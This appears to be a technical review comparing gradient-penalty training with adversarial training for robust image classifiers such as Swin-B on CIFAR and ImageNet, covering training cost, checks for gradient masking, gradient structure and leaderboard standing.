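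Smoother activations are not always better for adversarial training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varies how sharply the activation bends, as measured by its maximum second derivative. One family it tests is x/(1 + exp(−αx)), which is SiLU at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. The second derivative of this function is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the maximum was between 4 and 10. SiLU's maximum is 0.5 and GeLU's is about 0.8, so the best activations in these experiments bend much more sharply than either. The paper reports only one run per setting and does not test gradient penalties, for which the best range could be different.

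### Training time

A gradient penalty is cheaper than multi-step adversarial training, but it still takes much longer than ordinary training:

| Method | Network and data | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference penalty | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 |
| 7-step PGD | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | 5.3 to 5.9 |
| Finite-difference penalty | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Double backpropagation | Swin-B, ImageNet | 2.5 |
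| PGD-3 | Swin-B, ImageNet | 3.9 |

On Swin-B, a batch took 1.85 seconds with double backpropagation and 2.94 seconds with PGD-3, so the penalty took 63% as long. Double backpropagation needs five passes through the network per update and PGD-3 needs eight, which is almost the same ratio. The eight are one forward and one backward pass for the ordinary update, plus two more for each of the three attack steps. Double backpropagation therefore scaled to this network, despite Finlay and Oberman's worry that it would not, although the finite difference may still be faster.

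FGSM training is another alternative that needs a similar amount of computation. By the same count, it takes four passes, one fewer than the penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with FGSM and a random start, the network was slightly less robust than the penalised one up to epoch 43, and then its robustness collapsed. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but below 10% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network never collapsed. They did not compare the penalty with remedies for catastrophic overfitting that add little computation, such as N-FGSM. If one of these works as well on transformers as it did on CIFAR-10, there is much less reason to use the penalty.

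### Could gradient masking explain the result?

A method that shrinks gradients invites the suspicion of gradient masking. AutoAttack is a reasonable safeguard, because it combines gradient-based attacks with Square, a random search that needs no gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran several further checks on the penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points.
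- The extended version of AutoAttack, which includes attacks on a different loss, lowered it by 0.08 points.
- Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network left accuracy at 63.6%, against 54% for PGD on the penalised network itself. If its gradients were misleading, the borrowed perturbations might well have worked better.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew.

On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8. If gradient masking were present only in the penalised network, the two drops should have differed by more.

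AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a stronger attack might still fool the network on some of the remaining 51.6% of images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, a CIFAR-100 network with an added operation called MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation cut this to 42.25%. Swin-B with a gradient penalty has no comparable component to work around, and an error of similar size would still leave its accuracy near 49%. Large-scale masking therefore seems unlikely, but the exact gap to adversarial training is less certain.

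### How the trained networks differ

At clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks are nearly indistinguishable:

| Average on ImageNet | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm of the input gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spectral norm of the Hessian | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Linearity error in the ball | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

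The first two rows describe the loss at the image. The last gives the squared error of interpolating the loss between random points in the perturbation ball. The penalty reduced curvature as much as adversarial training did, although it has no curvature term like those of CURE or local linearity regularisation. In principle, a network could satisfy the penalty with a loss that is flat at the image but sharply curved.

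The difference between the two networks appears further from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images gradually towards their attacked versions and measured the loss along the way. The adversarially trained network started with a slightly higher loss, but the penalised network's gradient and curvature rose faster, and its loss soon overtook that of the adversarially trained network. A penalty that acts only at the data would be expected to fail this way, and the result fits the gap that widens with the radius. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* attributes its method's decline at larger radii to the same cause, an expansion that is accurate only near the input.

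The two networks also had different gradients at the clean images they misclassified. The adversarially trained network's gradients were almost always large there, while many of the penalised network's were small. Flattening the loss at these images cannot raise robust accuracy, because an image misclassified without an attack already counts as an error, so some of the penalty's effect is probably wasted.

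Adversarial training also left more gradient entries very close to zero, nearly all of them in the green colour channel. Nobody has explained this. Penalising the green channel twice as heavily lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 51.4%.

The differences are also visible in images generated using the networks. Helland and VanHoudnos started from random noise and changed it over 2,048 steps until their CIFAR-10 networks classified it as a chosen class. This produced recognisable parts, such as tyres or something like antlers, with the penalised networks, and more complete animals and vehicles with the adversarially trained ones. However, TRADES, the most robust, gave less recognisable images than PGD or FGSM training.

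### Penalising the direction of the gradient

In robust networks, the largest gradients lie along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the correlation between log gradient size and log edge strength across each image averaged −0.44 after ordinary training and +0.57 after training with either a gradient penalty or PGD-3. They then tested whether this pattern could itself produce robustness by training Swin-B with an edge penalty. The method picks a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigns higher probabilities, and the penalty falls as the cosine similarity between the gradient of that class's logit and a map of the image's edges rises. The trained network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy.

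That is over 60% of the robust accuracy from PGD-3, with no explicit penalty on the gradient's size. They take it as evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. To first order, however, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε·‖g‖₁, which depends on the size of the gradient's entries and not on their location. Alignment must therefore work indirectly, perhaps by stopping the network from relying on fine pixel patterns, which would also make its gradients smaller or more stable. A failed variant supports this reading. When they aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges, the gradients lay on the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

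A penalty on the direction of the loss gradient can fail to protect a network against attacks. The related method *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the input, and does the same at hidden layers. If the two are parallel, a small perturbation perpendicular to the input doesn't change the loss to first order. But an attacker can perturb the input in other directions. If the gradient is g = c·x, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can still raise the loss by ε·c·‖x‖₁ to first order, and the penalty doesn't limit c.

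They tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using only images that every compared network classified correctly. Average accuracies over five runs included:

| Attack | Adversarial training | DeepDefense | Edge alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 24.6% | 74.6% | 62.4% |
| APGD, with adaptive step sizes | 42.5% | 57.8% | 33.8% |
| Square | 27.9% | 57.3% | 45.1% |
| APGD aimed at chosen wrong classes | 28.0% | 19.4% | 15.4% |

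The targeted attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy no more than PGD did, but it cut DeepDefense's accuracy from 74.6% to 19.4%. This is a strong sign of gradient masking. The paper's table also lists 86% accuracy for the undefended network under AutoAttack, even though the targeted attack, one of AutoAttack's components, fooled that network on every image. The AutoAttack figures are therefore not credible. DeepDefense's advantage over adversarial training disappears under the strongest attack in the table.

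### Where the 2024 result stands now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ImageNet result on RobustBench at 4/255 is 62.1% under AutoAttack, with 78.8% clean accuracy. The network is an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B, with MeanSparse added. An adapted attack lowered the score of a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-100, so this figure may be a little high too. The 30 ImageNet networks on the leaderboard, the newest of which date from 2024, average 46.7%. The penalised Swin-B is about five points above that average and ten below the best result.

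The gradient penalty also causes a fairly small loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks with the same architecture. Swin-B lost 6.4 points with the gradient penalty and 7.0 with PGD-3 adversarial training.

Some adversarially trained networks do worse than the penalised Swin-B. To compare robust classifiers with human judgments, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, chose four adversarially trained networks. Their accuracies at 4/255, all on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, were:

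| Network | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 71.0% |

The sample is slightly easy, since this Swin-L scored lower, at 59.6%, on a larger set of images. Even so, the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 scored about two points below the 51.6% that Swin-B, also a base-size transformer, reached with the gradient penalty. On ImageNet, architecture and training recipe can therefore matter about as much as the choice between a gradient penalty and adversarial training.
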